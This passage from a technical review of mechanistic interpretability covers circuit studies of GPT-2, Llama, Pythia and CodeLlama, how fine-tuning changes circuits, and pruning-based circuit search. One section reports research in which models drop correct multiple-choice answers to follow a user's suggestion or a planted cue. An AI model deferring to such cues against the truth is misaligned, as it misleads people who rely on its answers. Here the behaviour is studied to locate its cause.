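This test is harsher than the original. Wang and colleagues ablated with averages over many sentences and compared only two names, whereas the divergence covers every possible next token. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used replacement prompts with the same place and object as the original prompts, the average divergence fell to 0.59, but the circuit still failed extremely in some cases, where it confidently repeated the subject or predicted a name from the replacement prompt. An explanation can therefore have an average faithfulness of 87% and still be wrong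 for some ordinary sentences.

The circuit for completing years performed better. Even in its ten worst cases, its first choice matched the model's. Hanna and colleagues also found that circuits for comparing years, prices and numbers in a sequence were largely faithful on one another's tasks. Researchers therefore have to test each circuit separately to find out how far it generalises.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

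Pruning could have identified many of the same heads, but it would not have revealed what information they pass to one another. Wang and colleagues investigated what the four S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers. The heads' outputs might steer the name movers away from the word "John" or away from the position where "John" first occurred. The researchers constructed prompts that changed one of these signals without the other, then substituted the four heads' outputs from those prompts into the original run. The table shows the resulting logit differences.

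| Signal about the name | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone is enough to make the model prefer "John". With both signals reversed, it prefers "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary". A simple sum describes all six results fairly well:

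$$\Delta \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{name}}$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. $S_{\text{name}}$ uses the same values for the name signal, and 0 for a random name. The formula's average error is 7% of the original logit difference. Wang and colleagues fitted it to these same six numbers, so it summarises the results and has not been tested on new ones. Still, the studies of BERT lack this kind of claim about mechanism, which specifies a signal, the heads that carry it and how editing the signal changes the answer.

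This level of detail is possible because the task is narrow. Every name is a single token, so positions line up between the original and altered prompts, and there are only two plausible names to compare. Each prompt also needs an altered version that removes the repeated name and changes little else. Seth and colleagues describe constructing such pairs as the main practical obstacle to using circuit discovery on new data. Bhaskar and colleagues learned their masks without altered prompts, so they could use MNLI as it was.

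The subject–object swaps in HANS come from templates, so researchers could build suitable pairs for them. Ordinary MNLI sentences vary in length and wording, and usually no obvious edit removes the information about who did what to whom while leaving everything else intact.

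## Entity tracking, arithmetic and new facts: circuits before and after fine-tuning

GPT-2 small learned to identify indirect objects in pretraining alone, so its circuit for that task cannot show what fine-tuning does to a mechanism. Several groups have since looked for a task's circuit in the same model before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning only strengthens an existing circuit, the model should keep most of that circuit's weaknesses on unfamiliar inputs, but if it builds a new one, the fine-tuning data alone may determine how the model generalises.

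### Tracking what is in each box

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied entity tracking, the ability to keep track of facts about the things a text mentions. Each prompt describes the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and so on) and ends with "Box F contains the". The correct next word is "apple", and guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. Because the description names each object before its box and the final sentence names the box first, a model can't answer by finding the same run of words earlier in the prompt and copying what follows.

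They compared Meta's language model Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna-7B was trained further on conversations with users, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B on arithmetic problems. Goat-7B's developers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them, while FLoat-7B's training changed all the weights. Training on arithmetic raised accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%, although the task has no obvious connection to arithmetic.

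Prakash and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the answer in Llama-7B and found a circuit of 72 attention heads, counting a head once for each position where it acts. They left all the MLP layers in place.

| Group | Heads | Where they act | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | At the "F" in the description | Gather information about that part of the description |
| Position detectors | 20 | At the "F" in the question | Work out where the right object is in the list |
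| Position transmitters | 7 | At the last word | Pass that position on |
| Value fetchers | 40 | At the last word | Attend to "apple" and copy it |

To identify these roles, the researchers swapped head outputs between prompts. Suppose one prompt asks about the first box in its list and another asks about the third. When the position transmitters' outputs from the second prompt replace those in the first, the model tends to name the third object in the first prompt's list. These heads must therefore carry a position, since the letter and object from the second prompt do not appear in the first. A learned mask selected the heads that carried the signal, 5 of the 7 transmitters and 14 of the 20 detectors. The structure readers showed no effect in any of these tests, so their role is a guess based on where they attend.

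The researchers then ran the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, with every other head replaced by its average output. They also searched for a new circuit in each of the arithmetic models. The table shows accuracy on the box task.

| Model | Full model | Llama-7B's circuit | Goat-7B's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 77% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 76% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 81% |
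| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 79% |

Llama-7B's circuit reaches at least 88% of the full model's accuracy in every fine-tuned version, while random circuits of the same size score almost zero. The circuits found in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B are much larger, with 175 heads each, but contain the same four groups of heads, with the same roles. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhanced an existing mechanism without fundamentally changing it.

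Each of the larger circuits includes only 54 of the original circuit's 72 heads, although they are described as approximately containing it. Most of the missing heads are value fetchers, of which 27 of 40 remain. Some of the missing heads may have become unimportant, or the search may have chosen between near-equivalent heads. The original circuit is also incomplete. With all the value fetchers removed, Llama-7B still gets 19% right while the circuit gets nothing right, so the model has backups that the circuit lacks.

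In the table, Llama-7B reaches 77% accuracy when only the heads in Goat-7B's circuit are kept. That is 11 points higher than the full Llama-7B, about two thirds of the gain from arithmetic training, with no weights changed. This is good evidence that much of the ability was already present in Llama-7B. Prakash and colleagues chose the heads for their effects in Goat-7B, so the choice was not tailored to make Llama-7B succeed. They suspect that some of the removed heads work against the right answer, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2.

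### Patching from one model into another

To find which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. It moves an activation between two models on the same prompt, instead of between two prompts in one model:

1. Run Goat-7B on a prompt and save the outputs of one group of heads.
2. Run Llama-7B on the same prompt, replacing the outputs of those heads with the saved ones.
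3. Let everything after those heads run with Llama-7B's own weights.
4. Repeat over many prompts and compare the accuracy with each model's normal accuracy.

Patching the outputs of Goat-7B's value fetchers into Llama-7B made it as accurate as Goat-7B. Patching in the position transmitters' outputs also raised its accuracy substantially. Patching from FLoat-7B gave the same pattern. These results show that Llama-7B can still use the fine-tuned models' activations. If fine-tuning had changed how the model encodes objects and positions, the patching could have failed completely.

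Patching the outputs of Goat-7B's value fetchers into Llama-7B brings it up to Goat-7B's level, but this does not show that fine-tuning improved the value fetchers themselves. They come last in the circuit, so their outputs also reflect the information they receive from Goat-7B's earlier heads. If fine-tuning had improved only the position signal, the value fetchers would attend to the right object more often, and patching their outputs would still bring Llama-7B up to Goat-7B's level. Patching the position transmitters also improves Llama-7B's performance, which suggests that at least part of the improvement arises earlier in the circuit.

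In a small test of unfamiliar wording in the same study, Prakash and colleagues took the position signal from altered prompts and patched it into ordinary ones. When the altered prompt had irrelevant text or different punctuation, the model gave the predicted object 34% to 38% of the time. This fell to 20% when the prompt had three extra boxes before the right one, and to 16% when it was worded "Box C contains the disk" instead of "the disk is in Box C". The model may therefore number the boxes as they appear, with a signal that also depends on the wording. Even in the best cases, patching worked only about a third of the time, so "position" is an incomplete description of what these heads carry.

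### Mathematical tasks the model could not do

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier studies had chosen tasks the base model could already do well. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematical problem that it initially did poorly on. The table shows its accuracy before and after fine-tuning with LoRA, including results for two number ranges in addition and subtraction.

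| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction, up to 100 | 46.9% | 97.4% |
| Addition and subtraction, up to 500 | 9.9% | 69.7% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 96.3% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7% | 92.7% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 92.8% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0% | 98.6% |

At ten checkpoints during fine-tuning, as well as at the start, they used EAP-IG, the gradient-based search from the previous section, to find a circuit that kept 5% of the model's edges. To measure how much the circuits changed, they averaged the changes between successive checkpoints:

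$$\text{change rate}=\frac{c_1+c_2+\dots+c_n}{n\,S_0}$$

Here $S_0$ is the number of nodes (or edges) in the initial circuit, and $c_k$ is the number that entered or left it in the $k$-th of the $n$ intervals between checkpoints. Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. The changes were concentrated in the middle layers and became smaller as accuracy levelled off. The larger models GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B showed the same pattern on addition and subtraction, as did Pythia when the researchers fine-tuned all its weights. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by changing the connections between existing components.

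Part of the gap between nodes and edges comes from the counting method. A component with 40 edges in the circuit still counts as the same node if 39 of them are replaced. An MLP layer is also a single node, so its thousands of neurons could change what they compute without affecting the node count.

A test of where to add trainable parameters gives better evidence that the changed edges matter. Wang and colleagues gave more parameters to the five layers with the most edge changes, and compared this with giving them to five random layers. On addition and subtraction up to 300, accuracy was 82.7% with the chosen layers and 77.5% with the random ones. On number sequences, it was 92.2% and 81.7%. The method needs the circuits from before and after fine-tuning, so it requires fine-tuning the model once before choosing where to put the parameters.

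### How a circuit can be faithful to a failure

The circuits were reasonably faithful even before fine-tuning, when the model got most answers wrong. Faithfulness was 77.5% for addition and subtraction up to 100, above 70% for the wider ranges, and above 80% for the other four tasks. This sounds contradictory, but faithfulness compares the circuit with the model and takes no account of the right answer. Wang and colleagues define it as

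$$\left(1-\frac{|F(M)-F(C)|}{F(M)}\right)\times 100\%,$$

where $F(M)$ is the full model's performance and $F(C)$ the circuit's. Suppose performance means accuracy, and the model gets 18.3% of sums right. A circuit that gets 14.6% right is then about 80% faithful, although it fails on more than five sums out of six.

A model that can't add still responds systematically to addition problems. It may predict that a number comes next, produce one of roughly the right size, or copy a digit from the question. A circuit that reproduces this behaviour is faithful, and it describes how the model produces its wrong answers. To check that such circuits are more than noise, Wang and colleagues altered between 10% and 90% of the problems and searched for the circuits again. The edges changed much less in the pretrained model than in one with random weights.

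Faithfulness before fine-tuning is therefore no evidence that the model had a working addition circuit. We should also expect large changes between the early and late circuits in Wang and colleagues' experiments, because the early one mostly produces wrong answers and the late one mostly right answers. Prakash and colleagues, by contrast, compared two circuits for a task that both models could largely do.

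### Starting ability explains only part of the difference

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, provide a broader comparison. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, drawing on 15 datasets, and searched for circuits throughout training. Instead of counting which edges entered or left, they added up the changes in each edge's effect:

$$\text{distance}=\sum_{\text{edges } i\to j}\left|I(i\to j)^{\theta}-I(i\to j)^{\theta'}\right|$$

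In this expression, $I$ is how much patching the edge changes the model's output, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after fine-tuning. Circuits changed less for tasks the model had already mastered than for those it had not. This supports the idea that starting ability is one reason Prakash and colleagues saw more continuity than Wang and colleagues.

Low starting accuracy can't be the only reason circuits change during fine-tuning. On a gender task where starting accuracy was above 85%, Chen and colleagues still found that many of the important components changed, and circuits changed even when starting accuracy was 100%. Attention components changed much more than MLP components. Some of the apparent change could also be measurement error, especially on tasks the model hadn't mastered, where circuits found on two random samples of the same data agreed less well.

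The fine-tuning data may also explain why the two studies' results differ. Wang and colleagues trained on the task they then analysed, so the training could directly reshape its circuit, whereas Goat-7B's arithmetic training improved box tracking only indirectly. The studies also measured different things. Prakash and colleagues compared sets of heads and what each group did, but did not count how many edges changed, so their results are compatible with substantial rewiring between heads that keep the same general role.

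Neither study establishes how the fine-tuned mechanism generalises. Wang and colleagues reserved 20% of each dataset for circuit analysis, but those problems had the same format and number range as the training problems. They also studied two-step problems such as "(61 − 45) × 45", which would have been a good test for a model trained only on single steps, but they fine-tuned the model on two-step problems first. Goat-7B became more accurate on the box task after training on arithmetic, which is itself generalisation. Cross-model patching shows where in the circuit this benefit appears, but not why arithmetic training produces it.

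### Arithmetic as a collection of small rules

Wang and colleagues' circuits show which components matter for arithmetic but not how those components compute the answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied this in pretrained models without fine-tuning. They analysed Llama3-8B in most detail and found similar results in Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. A typical prompt was "226 − 68 =", and every number was small enough to be a single token.

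They first used activation patching to find a circuit in which a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer there. The circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where 0 is the model with every component replaced by its average output and 1 is the full model. A linear classifier could accurately read the answer at the last position only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

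The next step was to open up those MLP layers. An MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons,

$$\text{output}=\sum_n h_n v_n,$$

where $h_n$ is how active neuron $n$ is and $v_n$ is a fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream. Patching neurons one at a time showed that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were specific to that operation.

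Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its vector raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number in the question is even or falls within a certain range. No single rule like this gives the answer, but several together can. In an invented example, one neuron raises the logits of numbers from 150 to 180, another those from 140 to 165, and a third those ending in 8. The only number whose logit all three raise is 158, the right answer to 226 − 68.

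Nikankin and colleagues then automated the classification. For each neuron, they listed the prompts on which it was most active or added most to the right answer's logit. They compared this list with the prompts that a rule should cover, and assigned the rule to the neuron if the overlap was above 60%. This classified 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation. The 91% depends partly on the choice of categories and threshold. The researchers based the categories on patterns they had noticed themselves, and a neuron can pass the 60% threshold while departing from its rule on many prompts.

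The ablation tests measure how removing neurons affects accuracy, regardless of how tidy the neurons' labels look. Setting all the neurons for one rule to zero lowered accuracy on prompts that the rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other prompts generally fell less. For individual prompts, the researchers also worked out which rules should apply and removed only the matching neurons. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer left accuracy near zero at every checkpoint they examined from step 23,000 to step 143,000.

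This method predicts which sums will go wrong when someone disables particular neurons. The studies of BERT make no such prediction about its heuristic core (the heads that every pruned subnetwork shares), because nobody has identified what each head contributes for a given sentence pair.

The two groups of researchers use "heuristic" for different kinds of rule. Judging entailment by word overlap gives a complete answer, which is wrong for a whole class of sentences. The arithmetic rules each narrow down the answer, and one that favours 150 to 180 causes no error when the result is in that range. A collection of such rules can therefore be very accurate on familiar numbers without being a general procedure for subtraction.

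Prompts that the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected it to fail where it had too few rules. On the prompts it got wrong, the neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly lower, so weak support seems to explain the errors better than missing rules. If the same is true of Pythia-1.4B, fine-tuning could improve its arithmetic by adjusting the strength of existing neurons, which would not show up in Wang and colleagues' count of nodes.

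A rule for results between 150 and 180 does not apply to results in the tens of thousands. Nikankin and colleagues did not test numbers that large, which Llama3-8B splits into several tokens, so the model could handle them by another method.

### Learning a fact and using its implications

*Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) comes closest to a circuit-style explanation of how models generalise from fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the language model OLMo-7B on invented facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". It could then complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese", although no training sentence connected John Doe with a language. The model had to combine a new fact (John Doe, Tokyo) with one it already knew (Tokyo, Japanese).

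A second dataset reversed the order, putting the known fact (Senso-ji is in Tokyo) before the new one ("The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe"). After learning the new fact, the model had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple.

Feng and colleagues divide the components involved into three kinds. Informative components store the new fact in their changed weights. Upstream components prepare the input that retrieves it, such as a representation of "John Doe". Downstream components turn the informative components' output into the answer, for example by converting "Tokyo" into "Japanese". Fine-tuning need not change the upstream or downstream components in any important way, because they can use abilities learned in pretraining.

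Each kind has its own test. Let $R$ be a score for the right answer, such as its log-probability, in the original model. For a component $C$, write $z_C$ for its input, $y_C$ for its output and $W_C$ for its weights, with a prime for values from the fine-tuned model. An informative component should raise the score when it alone gets its fine-tuned weights:

$$I_C = R[W_C\leftarrow W'_C]-R$$

A downstream component should raise the score when it keeps its old weights but gets the input it would receive in the fine-tuned model:

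$$D_C = R[\,y_C\leftarrow f_C(z'_C,W_C)\,]-R$$

Here $f_C$ is the component's computation. An upstream component should matter more once later layers contain the new fact. Its importance is the drop in score when a constant $y^*_C$ replaces its output, and the test compares this drop with new and old weights in the later layers:

$$U_C=\big(R[W'_{\text{late}}]-R[W'_{\text{late}},\,y_C\leftarrow y^*_C]\big)-\big(R-R[\,y_C\leftarrow y^*_C]\big)$$

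Running every intervention would take too long, so the researchers estimated the scores with gradients. For "John Doe lives in Tokyo", the informative components were mainly early and middle MLP layers at the name tokens. The downstream components were late MLP layers and attention heads at the last token. For the mayor facts, the early layers were upstream and the late layers were informative. In both cases, the model appeared to look up the two facts in sequence. *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, which moves selected fine-tuned weights into a pretrained model, also found two routes for retrieving new facts, one at the name tokens and one at the last token.

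### Testing the account of new facts

These results predict that where a model stores a fact will affect how it can use that fact. Feng and colleagues tested this by freezing either the first 24 layers or the last 8 during fine-tuning. They measured the right answer's average rank among the possible answers, where 0 means the model always ranked it first.

| Layers frozen | City facts | Mayor facts | Language implications | Landmark implications |
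|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.20 | 9.10 | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The models in the first three rows reproduce the facts equally well, but freezing the early layers and freezing the late layers damage opposite kinds of generalisation. With the early layers frozen, the model learns where John Doe lives but usually fails to give the language spoken there. The model with frozen late layers can give the language, but it usually fails to name the mayor when given a landmark. Similarly, the hundred copies of BERT performed alike on MNLI but differently on HANS, though here the researchers could predict which model would fail on which questions.

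Feng and colleagues also proposed that the downstream components arise when a model is trained on an implication of a fact it has already stored. The model can then either memorise the implication or learn to derive it from the stored fact. If the implication comes first, there is no stored fact to derive it from.

To test this, Feng and colleagues invented two relations, "dax" and "wug", and assigned an animal to each city. If Tokyo's animal is the tiger, "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". Some models were trained on all the dax facts before the wug implications, some on both mixed together, and others on the implications first. All learned the training sentences. The researchers then trained each model on dax facts about new people and tested it on the implications. The models trained on implications first did much worse. They still improved slightly, which Feng and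 colleagues attribute to another mechanism they have not identified.

The last prediction concerns the weights. If training on facts and then implications adds a way to use the facts, one should be able to move it into a model that knows different facts. Let $W_F$ be the weights after learning the facts, $W_{F,\text{Impl}}$ the weights after also learning their implications, and $W_{F'}$ the weights of a copy that learned different cities for the same people. The grafted model is

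$$W_{\text{graft}}=W_{F'}+\left(W_{F,\text{Impl}}-W_F\right).$$

As a control, the researchers grafted the change produced by learning the implications without first learning the facts. The table shows the average rank of the right answer.

| Model | Implications of its own facts | Implications of the original facts |
|---|---|---|
| No graft | 9.13 | 8.55 |
| Graft | 1.13 | 3.30 |
| Control graft | 8.38 | 0.43 |

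The graft mostly transferred the ability to work out an animal from a city, while the control transferred memorised animals. The value of 3.30 shows that the graft also transferred some memorised answers. The ordering and grafting experiments on Llama 3-8B, Gemma 2-9B and Qwen 2-7B gave further support.

Unlike the studies of boxes and arithmetic, this account explains why a fine-tuned model gets some new questions right and others wrong. It is less detailed than the circuit for indirect objects, because it identifies layers and token positions but not how particular heads or neurons turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese". The effect appeared only at some learning rates, and the experiments cover only combinations of two facts.

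Whether a model can build on a known fact may also depend on how it stores that fact. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took 70 known relations, such as the continent of a place, and gave each answer an arbitrary label. If the label for Europe is "crab", a model fine-tuned on "Paris, crab" should also answer "crab" for Munich. All eleven models they tested learned the training examples perfectly, but generalisation varied greatly between relations.

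The best predictor of accuracy on new places or other subjects was how well a linear classifier could read the original answer from the model's activations before fine-tuning. Within each model, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how common the subjects were in pretraining text, and the size of the relation. So a model may be able to state a fact but not build on it. The evidence is correlational, and showing causation would require changing how a model encodes a relation.

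### The same training data, different generalisation

The fine-tuning method matters as well as the facts. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the same reasoning dataset. They used supervised fine-tuning to train one copy to imitate worked solutions, and reinforcement learning to train the other with feedback only on its final answers. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, the supervised copy scored 69.2% and the reinforcement learning copy 71.4%. On CommonsenseQA, which asks everyday questions, they scored 30.1% and 76.1% respectively.

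The original model had scored 77.6% on CommonsenseQA, so reinforcement learning preserved an ability that supervised fine-tuning damaged. On some other tests, the reinforcement-learning model did better than the original. To look for the cause, Shi and colleagues trained a network called a sparse crosscoder, which describes the activations of several models with one shared set of features. They selected questions that the reinforcement-learning model got right and the original got wrong, and kept the features that were more active in the reinforcement-learning model on every task.

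Disabling these features made the reinforcement-learning model generalise worse, and amplifying them improved the original model. The reinforcement-learning model therefore depends on them to some extent. But the researchers selected the features because they were associated with success, and did not trace how the features produce an answer. The result therefore identifies a difference between the models but not the circuit behind it.

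### Several biases, one set of heads

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) is the strongest recent circuit study to test fine-tuned models on held-out kinds of input. Gupta, Zhang and Jin gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong option. The cue could be a user's comment such as "I think the answer is B", a fake earlier answer from the model, an irrelevant fact about option B, or the same question with a wrong label. They counted how often a model abandoned an answer that it got right without the cue.

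To find the heads responsible, they replaced each head's output with its output on the same question without the cue. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, patching eight heads at once in this way reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers in a test set, while patching eight random heads reversed at most 8%. The effect was spread over more heads in Qwen-2.5-14B. The researchers then chose heads using only three kinds of cue and tested them on the fourth. In the two models they tried, patching these heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the changes. The circuit therefore generalises across cues that look quite different.

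Gupta and colleagues also copied weights between models to test what cross-model activation patching leaves open. When they gave fine-tuned models the base model's query and output weights for these heads, the models followed cues about as often as before. To check that copying weights could have an effect, they copied a fine-tuned model's early layers into the base model, which then followed cues more often. So the difference between the base and fine-tuned models does not lie in the copied head weights, but it could still lie in what the heads receive from other layers.

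Fine-tuning can nevertheless bring the circuit into use. The Llama-3.1-8B base model rarely followed cues in chat format, partly because it rarely answered correctly in that format. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue, it followed cues at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. The eight heads the researchers had found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's fine-tuned version, accounted for 54% to 73% of the changed answers.

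In plain text, most base models already followed cues often, and fine-tuning made four of the six less likely to do so. Comparing the models only in chat format would make it look as if fine-tuning had created the bias. Pythia's arithmetic circuits raise a similar problem, because a model that can't do the task in a given format may still have much of the mechanism.

The researchers also compared successive versions of one model. In two training pipelines, Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, a final stage of reinforcement learning made cues more influential on questions that both versions answered correctly without them. Gupta and colleagues ran each version with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, leaving all its own weights in place. If $s$ is how much a cue raises the probability of the wrong option, the share of the difference that the swap transfers is

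$$M=\frac{s_{\text{swapped}}-s_{\text{own}}}{s_{\text{other}}-s_{\text{own}}}.$$

For "I think the answer is B", $M$ was between 0.61 and 0.73 in both pipelines and in both directions. The researchers had also held out two new kinds of cue. The versions differed measurably in three of the four combinations of pipeline and new cue, and $M$ was between 0.48 and 0.78 in those three.

The controls make this result slightly less clear. In the first run on the new cues, one random set of layers in Tulu-3-8B reached 0.47, almost as high as the lowest real result. Some random sets in the main Tulu experiment reached 0.63 to 0.74 because they included a layer with an important head from the circuit. When Gupta and colleagues excluded that layer, all 20 new random sets in each pipeline stayed below 0.3.

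Of these studies, this one still comes closest to explaining why two versions of a model that agree on ordinary questions behave differently on altered ones. Swapping attention in a few layers moves each version's behaviour most of the way towards the other's, including on held-out types of cue. The explanation applies mostly to multiple-choice questions, since the same heads had only a modest effect on free-form answers. It also leaves out what the six layers compute. Weakening the model's attention to cues reduced its response to correct hints as well as wrong ones, so the circuit seems to respond to the prompt favouring an option, whether or not that option is right.

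## Edge Pruning and sparse models: using pruning to find circuits

Researchers found most of the circuits in the last two sections by patching activations or using gradients to estimate the effects of patching. Pruning can also find circuits, if a learned mask switches off connections instead of whole components. This works in models with billions of parameters, but a learned mask can produce behaviour that the full model does not have.

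### Masking connections instead of components

A mask over connections can show how components interact, as well as which ones matter. In an invented model with three components, head A marks "doctor" as a repeated word, head B in a later layer compares the word's roles in the two sentences, and MLP layer C turns the result into an answer. A mask over components has one switch for each, so if all three matter, the search keeps all three, whether B uses A's mark or A and B send separate evidence to C.

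This model has ten possible connections, counting those from the input and to the output. If a search over connections keeps A→B and B→C but removes A→C, A's mark reaches C only through B. If it keeps A→C and B→C but removes A→B, B works without A's mark. The ablations of BERT's heuristic core could not distinguish these two cases.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, built a search of this kind. (Three of the four also wrote the BERT study.) In an ordinary transformer, A adds its output to the shared residual stream, so B and C both receive it. Edge Pruning instead keeps a list of all earlier outputs and gives each component its own sum:

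$$\text{input to } i=\sum_{j<i}\left(z_{ji}\,y_j+(1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\right)$$

Here $y_j$ is the output of component $j$ on the original prompt, with $y_0$ for the token embeddings, and $\tilde y_j$ is its output on an altered prompt. The switch $z_{ji}$ is 1 to keep the connection from $j$ to $i$ and 0 to remove it. A removed connection carries $\tilde y_j$, which is a realistic value but comes from a prompt with a different answer. Suppose the search keeps only the connections from the input to A, from A to B and from B to C. Then B's input is $\tilde y_0+y_A$ and C's is $\tilde y_0+\tilde y_A+y_B$, so B receives A's output on the original prompt while C receives A's output on the altered one.

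The rest of the search follows the BERT study. The weights stay frozen, and the loss combines the divergence from the full model's predictions with a sparsity penalty, which now counts edges. The search had trouble reaching high sparsity with switches on the edges alone, so Bhaskar and colleagues also gave each component a switch that cuts all its outgoing edges at once. An edge stays in the circuit only if its own switch and its source component's switch are both on.

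### GPT-2 and two compiled models

Using GPT-2 small, Bhaskar and colleagues compared the method with ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, and attribution patching, which scores all the edges with gradients. Unlike earlier studies, they tested the circuits on examples that had not been used to find them. The table shows each circuit's divergence from the full model (lower is better) and each method's running time for indirect object identification with 30 sentence templates. Each circuit leaves out about 96.6% of the edges.

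| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 (5.2 hours) | 0.88 (11.3 hours) | Too slow to run |
| Attribution patching | 3.47 (21 seconds) | 3.66 (43 seconds) | 3.78 (3.4 hours) |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 (46 minutes) | 0.22 (49 minutes) | 0.20 (51 minutes) |

Edge Pruning also did clearly better at predicting a later year in prompts about the length of a war. The three methods were closer on a single-template version of the name task and on choosing "he" or "she", especially when the circuits were large. Edge Pruning probably did better because ACDC and attribution patching evaluate each edge mostly on its own. If two edges can compensate for each other, both may look unnecessary, but a mask that removes both during training immediately increases the loss.

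The comparison used plain attribution patching, which Hanna and colleagues had found weaker than EAP-IG, so it does not show that masks beat the best attribution methods.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether the full model uses these edges by removing each one from the full model and, separately, from the circuit. The edges whose removal changed the full model's predictions also mattered in the circuit. Some edges mattered only in the circuit, perhaps because the full model has backups for them. This test gives better evidence than the circuit's performance alone, but it covers only edges the search kept. Repeating the search with twelve seeds gave almost equally faithful circuits that overlapped by 50% to 70%, measured as shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit.

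The correct circuit is known for two tiny transformers compiled from programs. One reverses a list, and the other calculates the proportion of "x" characters, the task on which Miller and colleagues showed that the ablation method matters. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly, using zero ablation. For the list-reversing model, the penalty needed some tuning because it was easily set too weak or too strong. The correct circuit in GPT-2 is unknown, so researchers can't use it to check whether they have set the penalty well.

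### Two circuits in CodeLlama-13B

Bhaskar and colleagues studied how CodeLlama-13B, a language model for code, evaluates logical expressions such as "(True and False) or True". The model has 13 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2 small, and 3.87 million edges. One prompt format contained an instruction to evaluate the expression, and the other gave three worked examples first. The researchers searched for a circuit for each format, using 32 high-end GPUs for about 35 hours per run, and then tested each circuit on both formats.

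| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instructions | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Found with instructions | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

Both circuits omit more than 99.96% of the edges and come within 3 points of the full model's accuracy in their own format. Their answers differ from the model's more often than the gap in accuracy suggests. The circuit found with examples is 2 points less accurate than the model but gives a different answer on almost 9% of the expressions.

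Bhaskar and colleagues infer that the model uses largely the same mechanism for both formats. The 653 shared edges make up 62.7% of the smaller circuit, while two random sets of these sizes would share 0.4 edges on average. Random selection is a weak baseline, as it was for BERT's nine core heads, because any circuit that reads "True" and "False" and outputs one of them may need many of the same edges. A circuit for a different true-or-false task would be a better comparison. Each circuit's accuracy in the other format is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism, but it also shows the limits of that sharing, since the circuit found with instructions is 15 points less accurate than the full model when the prompt contains examples.

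Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted very little of these circuits, describing only one pair of connected heads. In "True and False", L8.H16 attends from "and" to "True", and L10.H24 attends from "False" to "and", where it reads what L8.H16 wrote. Together the two heads could compute the value of the expression. The attention pattern stays the same when a bracketed expression replaces "True", so the researchers conjecture that the model computes with a guessed value for the bracketed part and checks it later. They did not test this conjecture, nor did they try expressions longer or more deeply nested than those in the search. An account of the mechanism would be most useful for such expressions.

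### DiscoGP and circuits that run alone

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, went further and masked individual weights as well as edges. Their method, DiscoGP, trains both masks with a loss of three parts. One part rewards the circuit for giving the full model's answer, and another penalises its size. The third concerns the complement, which is what remains of the model when the circuit is removed:

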